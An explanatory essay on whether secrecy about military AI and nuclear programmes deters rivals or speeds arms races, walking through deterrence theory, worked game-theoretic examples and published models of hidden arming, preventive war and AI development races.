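# Secret Military AI Programmes: Does Keeping Rivals Guessing Deter Them or Speed Up an Arms Race?

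## What military secrecy is meant to achieve and why it is disputed

Military secrecy means withholding facts about a country's forces and weapons from other governments, and usually from its own public. Its oldest purpose is to win battles, since an enemy who does not know about a weapon cannot prepare for it. Strategists disagree about whether secrecy also helps to prevent wars. The question has arisen again with artificial intelligence (AI), which armed forces are adopting largely without public disclosure. The Nation (2026) reported that the Pentagon had published very little about its contracts with AI companies before a dispute with one of them, Anthropic, revealed some of the details.

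Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. The American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946, in a passage quoted by the Modern War Institute, that the military's chief purpose had been to win wars and must from then on be to avert them. Surprise helps win wars but does little to avert them, because a weapon cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about it.

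In an arms race, rivals build up their forces in response to one another, often without any of them wanting a war. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. They respond in kind, which gives the first state a new reason to worry.

Opacity means withholding facts about a weapons programme, whether about its existence, performance or intended use. Strategic ambiguity means deliberately leaving a rival unsure whether a state has a capability or would use it. Unlike strategic ambiguity, opacity need not be aimed at foreigners, since a ministry may withhold facts out of habit or to avoid awkward questions at home.

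### Hiding existence, performance or use

It matters which fact a government hides. Sometimes it tries to hide that a programme exists. A 2018 Reuters story in The Japan Times described several classified American efforts to use AI to anticipate missile launches and to track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. The few public traces of these efforts were buried in jargon in the Pentagon's budget. In other cases a government acknowledges a weapon but hides how well it works. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Air Force wants the world to know that its new B-21 bomber is coming but will keep some of its features secret.

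A government may also hide when it would use a weapon that it is known to have. Britain has nuclear weapons, carried by four submarines, but in the *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* the UK government promised to remain deliberately ambiguous about when, how and at what scale it would contemplate using them. It also raised the ceiling on the stockpile to 260 warheads, having earlier aimed for 180, and stopped publishing figures for the operational stockpile and for deployed warheads and missiles.

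Every nuclear-armed state keeps some ambiguity about use, as a King's College London analysis observes. Britain's decision to withhold operational numbers was more contentious. BASIC, a think-tank that works on nuclear risk, complained that the government had "badged as ambiguity" what was really secrecy, which would let it change policy later without announcing it. The complaint has some force. Britain warns attackers by leaving them unsure whether it would fire, and it is hard to see how much hiding the operational figure adds to that warning while the overall ceiling stays public.

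### The case for keeping a rival guessing

The view that secrecy deters can be called the "black curtain" argument, because the American military calls its secret programmes "black". According to this argument, a rival that cannot measure a state's secret capabilities cannot rule out that an attack would end badly. Its missiles might fail to launch, or the state might have been following its submarines for months. The rival also cannot design a countermeasure, because its engineers need to know what they are countering. Since it can neither rule out the worst outcomes nor prevent them, it holds back.

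In its review, the British government asserted without argument that ambiguity complicates potential aggressors' calculations, makes a deliberate nuclear first strike less likely and contributes to stability. It also declared its capability "beyond doubt". British ambiguity therefore covers the details of a force whose destructive power is public knowledge, and much of the deterrence may come from that knowledge.

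Eric Drexler, a writer on the long-term effects of technology, makes a related case about AI in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*. He argues that even experts disagree about what present systems can do, that some research is secret, and that the uncertainty will probably last. This makes a bid for global dominance risky, which pushes states towards cooperative stability. However, Drexler attributes this uncertainty to the nature of the technology. If it lasts as he expects, it would restrain rivals even if governments did not add to it through secrecy.

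The main objection to secrecy comes from deterrence theory. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who held that a deterrent threat must reach the adversary clearly, bear on something the adversary values, be credible, and carry a reassurance that an adversary who complies will not be punished. Secrecy makes most of these conditions harder to meet. A state that wants to show its strength has to reveal or brandish something, which Lonergan considers especially hard with military AI. General John Hyten, then the second-ranking officer in the US military, made the same complaint about secret programmes in general shortly before he retired. Bloomberg quoted him as saying that deterrence requires communication and that "it's not not talking and hiding capability", though he added that declassifying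 everything would be foolish.

In a 2017 article for War on the Rocks, Green and Long discuss clandestine capabilities, which lose much of their military value once a rival knows of them. American leaders kept quiet about their success in tracking Soviet missile submarines for this reason. But a hidden capability cannot deter a rival, as with the unannounced Doomsday Machine in the film Dr. Strangelove. Green and Long describe a form of selective disclosure in which a state tells its rival that it can find the rival's submarines but keeps the method secret. The weakness of this approach is that a state without the ability could make the same claim.

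So the "black curtain" argument has some force when a rival knows that a programme exists and must guess at its performance, but none when the rival suspects nothing. An intermediate case is a government that sees a rival's large classified budgets and worries, even though it knows of no particular weapon. It would take historical evidence to show whether such a vague worry has ever stopped an attack.

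### The case that guessing makes things worse

The opposing argument also assumes that the rival cannot measure the capability. But because the rival's planners are responsible for their country's survival, they turn to worst-case planning, arming against the most the other side might have rather than the most likely amount. The rival builds faster and begins to see hostile preparation in neutral acts, such as a routine exercise or a new data centre. The first state takes this build-up as confirmation of its own suspicions and adds to its forces in turn.

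*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's classic 1978 account of the security dilemma. The severity of the dilemma depends on whether taking territory is harder than holding it, and on whether one state can tell another's offensive capabilities from its defensive ones. Secrecy removes the evidence needed to tell them apart.

Fear can also lead a state to launch a preventive attack, striking now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that states have gone to war for fear that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They are less sure this would happen over AI, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as science fiction, and because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China,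 both have nuclear weapons. Still, Rendall and his co-authors think a government might risk even nuclear war if it could see a rival's AI improving itself at runaway speed.

Both arguments start from a rival that fears military capabilities it cannot measure. They differ on whether that fear leads the rival to hold back from attacking or to arm itself. Often it can do both. A government can stay out of a fight this year while doubling its military spending so that it will be less afraid in five years. Secrecy would then have deterred an attack and sped up an arms race, and supporters of either argument could cite the case as evidence.

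The reassurance in Schelling's list matters a good deal because a rival that believes restraint will keep it safe has less reason to spend on arms. It has no grounds for that belief if it cannot tell what the hidden weapon is for, however cautious it may be in the meantime.

Neither argument covers the case in which the secret holds and the rival does nothing. Another War on the Rocks article describes the classified programme as a way to preserve a future advantage and delay the adversary's response, temporarily suspending the interaction between the two sides. A weapon hidden that well does not deter or provoke anyone until it is discovered.

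### Three dangers under one name

"Arms-race risk" can mean faster arming, cutting corners on safety, or a higher chance of war. Writers easily slip from one meaning to another, but evidence for one danger is not evidence for the others. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of how smaller wars affect AI development, concludes that AI-enabled weapons will probably spread and arms-race dynamics will intensify, but that the resulting rise in the chance of great-power war is uncertain and may be modest. One reason is that cheap drones and dense sensor coverage in Ukraine have led to very heavy losses in armoured assaults, and an advantage for defenders tends to make a rivalry more stable.

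The same study examines whether "arms race" is the right label for what may be ordinary modernisation. The defence analyst Paul Scharre also doubts the label. In an interview with Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1% of the US defence budget and described the contest with China as one over which organisation can adopt the technology successfully. The budget share is weak evidence about pace, though, because software costs less than ships and a rush to put it into service could leave total spending almost unchanged.

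Rendall and his co-authors fear that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most competent humans at most mental tasks, would become a race to the bottom on safety in which people eventually lose control of what they have built. Companies and governments can cut corners without secrecy, but a team that believes an unseen competitor is close behind has a motive to shorten its tests, and outsiders cannot see it doing so.

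Secrecy may lower one danger and raise another. While a programme stays hidden, rivals have nothing to respond to and may arm more slowly, but if the weapon then appears in the middle of a crisis, the chance of war may rise sharply. A partly visible programme could make a rival too cautious to attack but also hurry it into fielding barely tested systems. The essays in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discuss a related question, whether the ambiguous years before AGI are more dangerous than the race itself.

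The effect of secrecy is hard to isolate in the British case because ministers announced a larger nuclear stockpile together with the new secrecy about numbers. The Arms Control Association's *New UK Defense Strategy A Troubling Step Back on Nuclear Policy* predicted growing competition and distrust between nuclear-armed states, but attributed them to the larger stockpile.

### What is different about AI

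Satellites can count missile silos, but AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it. Tests of its abilities are also imprecise, so two governments may each conclude that they would win. Some of the physical infrastructure is visible. Hickey points out that training a leading model uses enough power and water, and gives off enough heat, for satellites and sensors to detect the site, and that a single company, ASML, makes the lithography machines behind the most advanced chips. But detecting the site does not show what the model is for. Hickey also expects military systems to run mostly on older chips, which makes counting chips a rough guide. And fine-tuning, which is inexpensive extra training on specialised data, can give a civilian model a military skill after an inspection.

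Hickey's main concern is that the same models serve civilian and military users. A government cannot give them up without giving up economic growth, and its rivals cannot easily tell which use it intends. Hickey calls the ease of telling "distinguishability" and rates it for each ingredient of AI: very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for computing power, medium for software and high only for military hardware. By contrast, the American Aegis missile-defence system could stop short- and medium-range missiles but would have done poorly against longer-range ones, so the United States could deploy it to signal to Russia that it was worried about Iran. Deploying a model that adapts to new tasks sends a weaker signal of intent, although converting the weapon around it would still take new hardware.

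This reasoning supports the view that opacity leads to misreading. But Hickey omits, for lack of space, settings such as nuclear stability, where opacity may play a different role. The paper's historical case is also a treaty on missiles, so it identifies a mechanism without showing that AI has yet triggered it.

Owners, too, are often unsure how well their systems work. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions, and Lonergan adds that even the engineers who build generative models struggle to trace how a model reached an output. Developers find out what a model can do by testing it. Hickey notes that they often test civilian uses openly, while armed forces typically test theirs covertly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes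 a common cycle in which people at first expect more of a technology than it delivers and later may trust it less than it deserves. A state may therefore be hiding a weakness that it has not discovered, and its rival may fear a system that would fail. That fear can still have consequences. Davis (2019) argued in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* that if AI seemed able to find and destroy a country's nuclear forces, the perception as well as the capability could upset deterrence.

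Copies of AI models also spread fast. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, fit into relatively small files that a thief could take without being easily detected. A rival does not always need to steal them, either. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can harvest the logic of the publicly released models on which Pentagon systems rest through distillation, training a new model on the answers of an existing one. With stealth aircraft, knowing the theory was still far from having a working bomber. Collier (2026), in *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth*, recounts that American engineers learned part of the theory from openly published Soviet journals, while the Soviet military showed no interest in applying it to aircraft. A rival who copies an AI model, by contrast, already has much of the working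 product.

In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, described the first-mover advantage in AI-assisted cyber operations as "significant but perishable". Whoever holds such an advantage has a reason to use it early, or as leverage while it lasts, rather than hide it for long.

### Where evidence can come from

Direct evidence is scarce. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concedes that AI is too new in the nuclear domain for an empirical assessment. Formal models, which work out what calculating rivals would do under stated assumptions, can show whether either argument is consistent and which condition decides the result, but not whether real governments meet that condition. Arguments about secret projects to build superhuman AI have even less evidence behind them, and are most useful for identifying the premises each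 side relies on.

The Cold War record and the histories of Israel and Iraq contain decisions with real stakes, though the cases are few and concern weapons that were easier to count than software. Wargames and experiments let researchers vary what each side knows, but the players risk nothing. Reporting on present-day programmes provides evidence of what governments hide and much less about how their rivals react. The record of inspections, declarations and hotlines is relevant to whether a state that wanted to be more open could prove its restraint without exposing its weaknesses.

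## Formal models of hidden arming and attack

In the formal models closest to the dispute about secrecy, one state decides whether to arm, possibly in secret, and the other decides whether to attack. The models differ on whether secrecy increases or reduces arming, mostly because their assumptions differ about why the second state would attack and how long a weapon takes to build.

### A worked example

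This example uses made-up numbers, not figures from the published papers. An attacker gains 10 if it strikes an unarmed state and loses 20 if it strikes an armed one. The defender loses 3 by arming. If it is attacked, it loses 12 if it is unarmed, or 2 if it is armed, in addition to the 3 it lost by arming.

| | Attacker strikes | Attacker holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Defender is armed | Attacker −20, defender −5 | Attacker 0, defender −3 |
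| Defender is unarmed | Attacker +10, defender −12 | Attacker 0, defender 0 |

Suppose first that the attacker can see whether the defender has armed. It will attack only if the defender is unarmed. The defender therefore loses 12 if it stays unarmed and 3 if it arms, so it always arms and there is no war.

Now suppose that the attacker cannot see whether the defender has armed. If it expected the defender to arm for certain, it would never strike, so the defender could secretly stay unarmed and save its 3. If it expected the defender never to arm, it would always strike, so the defender would do better to arm. Neither pattern is an equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. In the only equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two choices.

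Let p be the probability that the defender arms and q the probability that the attacker strikes. The attacker is indifferent when striking brings it the same as holding back, which is nothing:

10(1 − p) − 20p = 0, so p = 1/3.

The defender is indifferent when staying unarmed costs as much as arming:

12q = 3 + 2q, so q = 0.3.

The defender's expected loss is 12 × 0.3 = 3.6. Hiding cuts the chance that the defender arms from 100% to one in three, but raises the chance of war from zero to 30%. In a third of those wars, the defender turns out to be armed. Hiding leaves the defender worse off by 0.6, while the attacker averages zero in both cases.

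The "black curtain" argument is partly right about this game, since the attacker holds back 70% of the time even though the defender is unarmed two-thirds of the time. But a more frightening weapon does not make the attacker hold back more often. If the attacker lost 90 instead of 20 by attacking an armed state, the defender would rely on the weapon's reputation and save money by arming only one time in ten. The attacker would still strike 30% of the time, because q, the probability of attack, depends only on the defender's payoffs.

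An armed defender in this example would also do better to prove that it is armed, if it could. It expects to lose 3.6 if it keeps its weapon secret, but it would lose only 3 if it proved it had one, because the attacker would stay away. Every armed defender would therefore reveal its weapon, and the attacker would conclude that any defender that stayed silent was unarmed. Secrecy lasts only if the defender cannot prove what it has or if proving it would do the defender some harm.

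### The state that cannot arm

The example can be extended to include a state that cannot build the weapon. If the attacker can see this, it always attacks, and the state loses 12. If the attacker cannot tell this state from one that might be armed, the state faces the same 30% chance of attack as the others and loses 3.6 on average. Ambiguity therefore leaves it 8.4 better off, but leaves a state that could have armed openly 0.6 worse off. The attacker is also worse off, because it gives up a certain gain of 10 against each state that cannot arm.

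This protection depends on how many states cannot arm. For the attacker to stay unsure, a third of all the states it might face must be armed. If half of them cannot arm, the other half must arm two-thirds of the time to keep the overall share at a third. Once more than two-thirds cannot arm, too few states are armed to deter the attacker even if all the rest arm, and it strikes everyone.

An older model by the economist Joel Sobel has the same winners and losers. According to Baliga and Sjöström's *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), countries in Sobel's model cannot choose their strength, and weak ones benefit from doubt, while strong ones dislike it because it stops them from taking advantage of the weak. Baliga and Sjöström ask what happens when a weak country can decide to become strong.

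### When doubt takes the place of a weapon

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a small power may invest in advanced weapons, and the investment may fail. A big power, which cannot see the investment or its result, then decides whether to attack. The small power can invite inspectors, who cost little and never make mistakes. Each side is also unsure what the other wants. The big power may be a dove that never wants to attack, a hawk that wants to attack whether or not the small power is armed, or an opportunist that attacks only if the small power is probably unarmed. The small power is usually "normal" but may be "crazy", meaning it might, for instance, share its weapons with terrorists.

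That last possibility explains why an armed state keeps quiet. If a normal state revealed its weapons unexpectedly, the big power might take it for a crazy one and attack to disarm it. Baliga and Sjöström defend this inference by arguing that a crazy state values its weapons more and so has more to gain by showing them. But their result depends on the inference. If a crazy state's weapons did not frighten the big power enough, the ambiguity would break down as in the worked example, and full disclosure would be the only equilibrium.

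When the small power always discloses, it always invests, because an opportunist will attack it if it turns out to be unarmed. When it never discloses, doubt gives it some protection and a normal state may invest less often. Both patterns can be equilibria under the same conditions. The gain from secrecy depends on what Baliga and Sjöström call the normalised cost of investing:

normalised cost = cost of investing ÷ (chance of success × value of the weapon in a war).

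If this cost is high, the small power would not arm even in the open, and the usual case for inspections holds. If it is low, the small power will very probably try to arm whatever happens, so at least some opportunists prefer inspections because they can learn from them when it is safe to attack. In an intermediate range, ambiguity reduces arming so much that every kind of big power prefers it, even opportunists.

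An attacker can gain from not knowing whether the defender is armed. Suppose the worked example is changed so that the attacker also loses 2 whenever the defender is armed and at peace, because it dislikes living beside the weapon. If arming is visible, the defender always arms and the attacker always loses 2. If arming is secret, the defender arms about 36% of the time and the attacker's average loss falls to about 0.7, while the defender still loses 3.6 instead of 3. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, ambiguity can also benefit the big power and harm the small one, which suffers when an opportunist attacks it by mistake.

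Their assumption that a programme can fail also weakens the lesson that hiding raises the chance of war. Openness kept the peace in the original example only because every defender could count on having a weapon to show. If arming in that example costs 2 and succeeds only half the time, a defender in the open tries to arm and the attacker strikes whenever the attempt fails, so there is war half the time. Under secrecy, the defender tries to arm two-thirds of the time and the attacker strikes 40% of the time. Secrecy therefore makes both arming and war less likely, and it lowers the defender's expected cost from 8 to 4.8.

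Baliga and Sjöström then let the big power send a message before the small power invests. Opportunists send a tough message, in effect a demand for inspections, and the small power responds by investing for certain and showing any weapons it obtains. Doves send a conciliatory message, and so do hawks, who plan to attack anyway and want to face as few weapons as possible. After this message, the small power invests less and reveals nothing. If hawks are too common compared with doves, the small power stops believing the conciliatory message and this equilibrium no longer exists.

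This model omits the period in which a rival could destroy the small power's half-built weapon. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that real programmes take several steps and that a state may be vulnerable to attack partway through, but they leave the problem for later work.

### Preventive attack on a suspected programme

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, centre their model on that vulnerable period and reach the opposite conclusion about arming. They find that when investment in arms is perfectly transparent, the threat of preventive war deters the build-up and peace prevails. A state that can arm secretly is tempted to do so and finish before its rival can respond. The rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

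Unlike the opportunist in the other model, the attacker here fears that a weak target will become strong and demand more. While the target is weak, the attacker would rather bargain than fight, because it can get good terms. In the two-period version of the game, the target decides in the first period whether to pay for forces that will be ready in the second. If it does, the attacker detects the programme with some probability, and there are no false alarms. The attacker then either offers a division of whatever is in dispute or starts a war, which stops the programme.

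Debs and Monteiro derive three conditions from this set-up. If arming would cost the target more than it could gain from being stronger, it does not arm. If a preventive war would cost the rival more than the shift in power, the rival does not fight even when it has clear evidence, and the target can arm in safety. When both arming and preventive war would be worth their cost, the outcome depends on intelligence. The target refrains if

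(chance of escaping detection) × (gain from arming) ≤ (cost of arming).

Otherwise the target arms some of the time. The rival always attacks if it detects a programme, and sometimes attacks when it doesn't.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much detection matters in their formulas. Suppose arming shifts 4 units from the rival to the target but uses up 1 of the target's own, and war destroys 2.

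| Chance that the rival detects a programme | Chance that the target arms | Chance of war | Share of wars fought against a target that had not armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | none |

Debs and Monteiro prove in general that better intelligence makes war less likely and makes a smaller share of wars mistaken. They call a war mistaken if the target had not armed, as when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003. But the table also shows that, below the threshold, better detection goes with more arming. The better a rival's intelligence, the more finding nothing reassures it, so the target must arm more often for the rival to stay suspicious enough to attack. Partial transparency could therefore reduce the chance of war while making an arms build-up more likely, until detection is good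 enough to stop the build-up altogether.

So when arming is visible, the defender always arms in the worked example and never does in Debs and Monteiro's model. In the worked example, the weapon is ready at once and the attacker attacks if the defender is weak, so a defender that can't hide its arming needs the weapon. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the weapon takes time to build and the attacker fears that the defender will become strong, so a defender that can't hide its arming doesn't dare to start. A government deciding how much to hide would need to know which kind of rival it faces.

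*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, an article in the Journal of Theoretical Politics, models a state with two possible enemies, one inclined to attack if the state is weak and the other inclined to attack pre-emptively if the state is becoming strong. Revealing either weakness or growing strength would invite an attack from one of them. Ambiguity can therefore be an equilibrium, depending on how hawkish the two adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

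Debs and Monteiro's transparent peace also favours the side that might attack. The target stays weak and accepts the terms a weak state can get, which gives it a motive to hide even though hiding creates the risk of war. Promising good behaviour may not solve the problem either. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage and wants to reassure a rival considering preventive war. In one version, the state can make a pledge that carries a penalty if broken. There is no equilibrium in which only a restrained state makes the pledge and is believed, because an aggressive state would also make it to avoid being attacked. The pledge keeps the peace only if the penalty is at least as large as what the state could gain by exploiting its advantage, in which case even an aggressive state keeps its word.

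For the United States and China, the condition about the cost of war is probably the most important. A preventive war between nuclear powers could do more harm to the attacker than almost any shift in power that AI might bring. If so, Debs and Monteiro's model predicts that the side with something to gain will arm and that the other will not attack, whether or not it can see the programme. Secrecy would then have little effect on the chance of war. The prediction changes if one side believes that the other's system would be decisive, or if it has a less destructive way than war to stop the programme.

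### When both sides arm

Only one side can arm in the models so far, but both can in Meirowitz and Sartori's *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008). The two states start with no secrets from each other. Each invests in military capacity, and then they bargain in a crisis. If the bargaining fails, they fight a war whose outcome depends on what each has built. Meirowitz and Sartori show that each state has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. The result holds across a large class of models, whereas their 2006 working paper, *Secrecy and War*, analysed only one.

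The reasoning resembles the hidden-arming half of the worked example. Suppose each state knew how strongly the other would arm, so both expected a peaceful settlement. Either could then secretly spend less on arms and still get the settlement its supposed strength had earned. Both know this, so neither can count on the other to have armed as expected. Each state's arming therefore stays unpredictable, and sometimes the two disagree about who is stronger and fight.

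In Meirowitz and Sartori's model, states create the uncertainty themselves by acting in their own interest, whereas in most accounts of misreading, a state starts with a secret and its rival guesses wrong about it. If the model is right, a government cannot remove the danger just by publishing an accurate figure for its current forces. It would also have to show that it will not secretly change them later.

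When both sides arm, doubt about motives can also have the opposite effect to the one doubt about weapons had in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Their earlier paper, *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), models two players who simultaneously decide whether to acquire new weapons. Nearly every player prefers that neither acquire them, but wants them if the other is getting them. A small share of players want them regardless, and nobody can tell who these players are. Under some conditions, an arms race becomes certain. A peaceful player arms in case it faces a committed armer, other peaceful players arm because they expect that precaution, and the fear spreads to players who would otherwise have felt safe.

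The players in that model hide their intentions. It supports the argument that secrecy speeds up arming, at least where two similar rivals can match each other. In the 2008 model, the big power already has advanced weapons and does not respond to the small power's investment by investing too, so uncertainty about the small power's arsenal cannot start a race.

Baliga and Sjöström find that if committed armers are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which exchanging messages before deciding whether to arm brings the chance of a race close to zero, even though the players can send any message without penalty and cannot verify what they are told. However, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2013), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, warn that institutions which make war less likely once a dispute has begun can encourage states to arm and start more disputes,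 because they have less reason to fear war. Whether diplomacy reduces arming may depend on whether it happens before or after states invest in arms.

### More rounds, unknown payoffs and countermeasures

Because governments interact repeatedly, Debs and Monteiro extend their game to run indefinitely, with a preventive war that delays the target's programme for a limited number of periods. Their findings about intelligence still hold. The rival can now also encourage restraint by offering the target better terms in every period for as long as it sees no sign of arming. But more generous terms make war more tempting to the rival, since a war would disarm the target for a while without any concession. They show that the bargain can fail even when both sides care a great deal about the future.

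Baliga and Sjöström point out that the small power need not choose at random whether to arm. If only the small power knows what its programme would cost, it can arm whenever the cost is low enough, and the big power faces the same uncertainty as if the choice were random. In the worked example, a defender facing a 30% chance of attack gains from arming if it can do so for less than 3. If a third of possible defenders are in that position, those states arm, the rest do not, and the attacker's odds are unchanged.

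Formal models reach different conclusions about how governments respond to uncertainty in general. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) models a government that divides resources with an opposing group whose military power it does not know. The government prefers a division that guarantees peace when the uncertainty is small, but is willing to risk war when the uncertainty is large. One explanation is that guaranteeing peace means satisfying the strongest opponent the government might face, which requires giving up more as the range of possibilities widens. By contrast, *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* argues that states on average become more prudent as the outcome of a war becomes harder to predict.

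These two claims are compatible. The second concerns chance in fighting, which makes the outcome uncertain for both sides. A hidden arsenal, by contrast, leaves only one side uninformed, so the two may expect different outcomes. An AI system that has never been in combat creates both kinds of uncertainty. Its owner does not know how well it will work, which favours caution, and the rival does not know what the owner has learned from testing it.

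The worked example also assumes that showing a weapon does not reduce its value. Lindsey (2015) questions this assumption in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*. He observes that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to reveal their capabilities credibly at little cost, so the difficulty of proving strength cannot fully explain why states conceal it. He argues that they conceal it because an opponent who does not know what it faces may choose a worse military strategy.

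Countermeasures can reverse the results of the worked example, so that secrecy makes arming more likely and war less likely. Suppose that an attacker that has seen the weapon can neutralise it and then gain 10, as it would against an unarmed state. Arming openly would then waste money, so the defender does not arm, the attacker always strikes, and the defender loses 12. If the defender can arm secretly, the weapon still works and the original calculation applies. The defender arms one time in three, war occurs 30% of the time, and the defender's expected loss is 3.6.

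This is the best case for the "black curtain" in any version of the example, and it applies to clandestine capabilities that the rival already suspects. An undisclosed flaw in the rival's software might qualify, because the rival can fix the flaw once it knows where to look. The protection would weaken if the rival could find and repair such flaws by searching its own systems.

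## Formal models of races to a new technology

The models of hidden arming are about war, but a state racing to build a new technology can cause a disaster without fighting anyone if it skips safety work to finish first. In some models of such races, a team that can see how close its rival is takes more risks than a team that has to guess. Supporters of secret AI projects could cite this result, though it holds only under certain conditions.

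### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster for everyone.

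A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Abandoning all precautions raises a team's score by one point, so µ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team that takes no precautions always beats one that takes every precaution if µ is 0.5, but only 72% of the time if µ is 4.

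Armstrong and his co-authors work out how careful the teams will be under three conditions. Suppose there are two teams and neither knows any capabilities, including its own. Each then has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d ÷ µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting the rival win. But it also adds d to the risk of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

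s × e ÷ µ = 1/2, so s = µ ÷ 2e, up to a maximum of 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, its safety level is that capability divided by 1 + e, again with a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they would seldom win by being careful, so they have little to lose.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader has to stop the other team from trying to overtake it. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability and s its safety level. The laggard can win only by setting its own safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard has no reason to overtake if

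s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, so s ≤ Δ ÷ e.

The leader can therefore afford to be completely safe if it is far ahead, but has to take almost no precautions if the two are nearly level. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams:

| Importance of skill (µ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Both teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
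| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When µ is 2 and e is 1, a team with a capability of 1.2 that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at 0.6, so its AI causes a disaster 40% of the time if it wins. If the team can see that its rival has a capability of only 0.2, it takes every precaution and the risk falls to zero. If it sees a rival at 1.0, it cuts its safety level to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. Knowing the rival's capability therefore makes one-sided races safer and close races more dangerous, and at these settings the added danger is larger on average than the added safety.

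The case for secrecy gets stronger as capability becomes more important. When each team knows only its own capability, a reckless winner must be weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When teams know both capabilities, a reckless win requires only that the two be close in capability, which is more likely. Doubling µ, the importance of capability, from 2 to 4 therefore cuts the risk to a quarter of its previous level if teams know only their own capability, but only to a little over half if they know both.

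With less enmity, the order can reverse, making openness safer. In the last row of the table, a laggard is fairly content to let the leader win, so the leader takes full precautions if it can see that it has a modest lead. Without that information, it keeps taking unnecessary risks. At an enmity of 0.5, openness is safer until µ reaches about 1.67.

Armstrong and colleagues call this effect "the curse of too much information". They suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when skill matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret when skill matters more or enmity is higher. They add in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust, which makes agreements between teams harder to reach.

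Secrecy cannot produce the safest column in the table, where teams don't know even their own capability, because it hides a team's capability only from its rivals. In 2013, Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI researchers were in effect ignorant of their own capabilities because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. A government that tests its own systems is much less ignorant, so its real choice is between the last two columns.

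### Adding luck

In that model, the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, because a less capable research team sometimes makes the discovery first. Two states compete under the same three information conditions, but now a state's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

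where the lead is its score minus its rival's. The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and an 88% chance if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, as in the 2013 model.

In both models, states are safest when none of them knows any state's capabilities, including its own. The models' results can differ on whether states should know each other's capabilities. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, openness is riskier than secrecy when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6.

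When luck plays a larger part in who wins, it has two opposite effects. A reckless state that is behind wins more often, which raises the risk, but cutting corners also becomes less likely to change the result, so states do it less. Under openness, the most dangerous races are nearly even, and in those races a little more luck sharply reduces the reward for recklessness, so both states quickly become more careful. Under secrecy, a state that knows it is weak keeps taking risks, because it expects to face a stronger rival and a little more luck hardly changes its calculation.

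Openness adds little risk in this example even when luck plays no part. In that case, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5% for both conditions. The case for secrecy is stronger at higher values of µ, as in the third row of the table.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect m to be low early in a project, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a technology improves on an existing one. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. Emery-Xu and his co-authors argue that American scientists became more willing to sacrifice safety as this uncertainty shrank. They cite the first nuclear test, which went ahead even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also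 entered the war by then, which would also explain why scientists accepted more risk.

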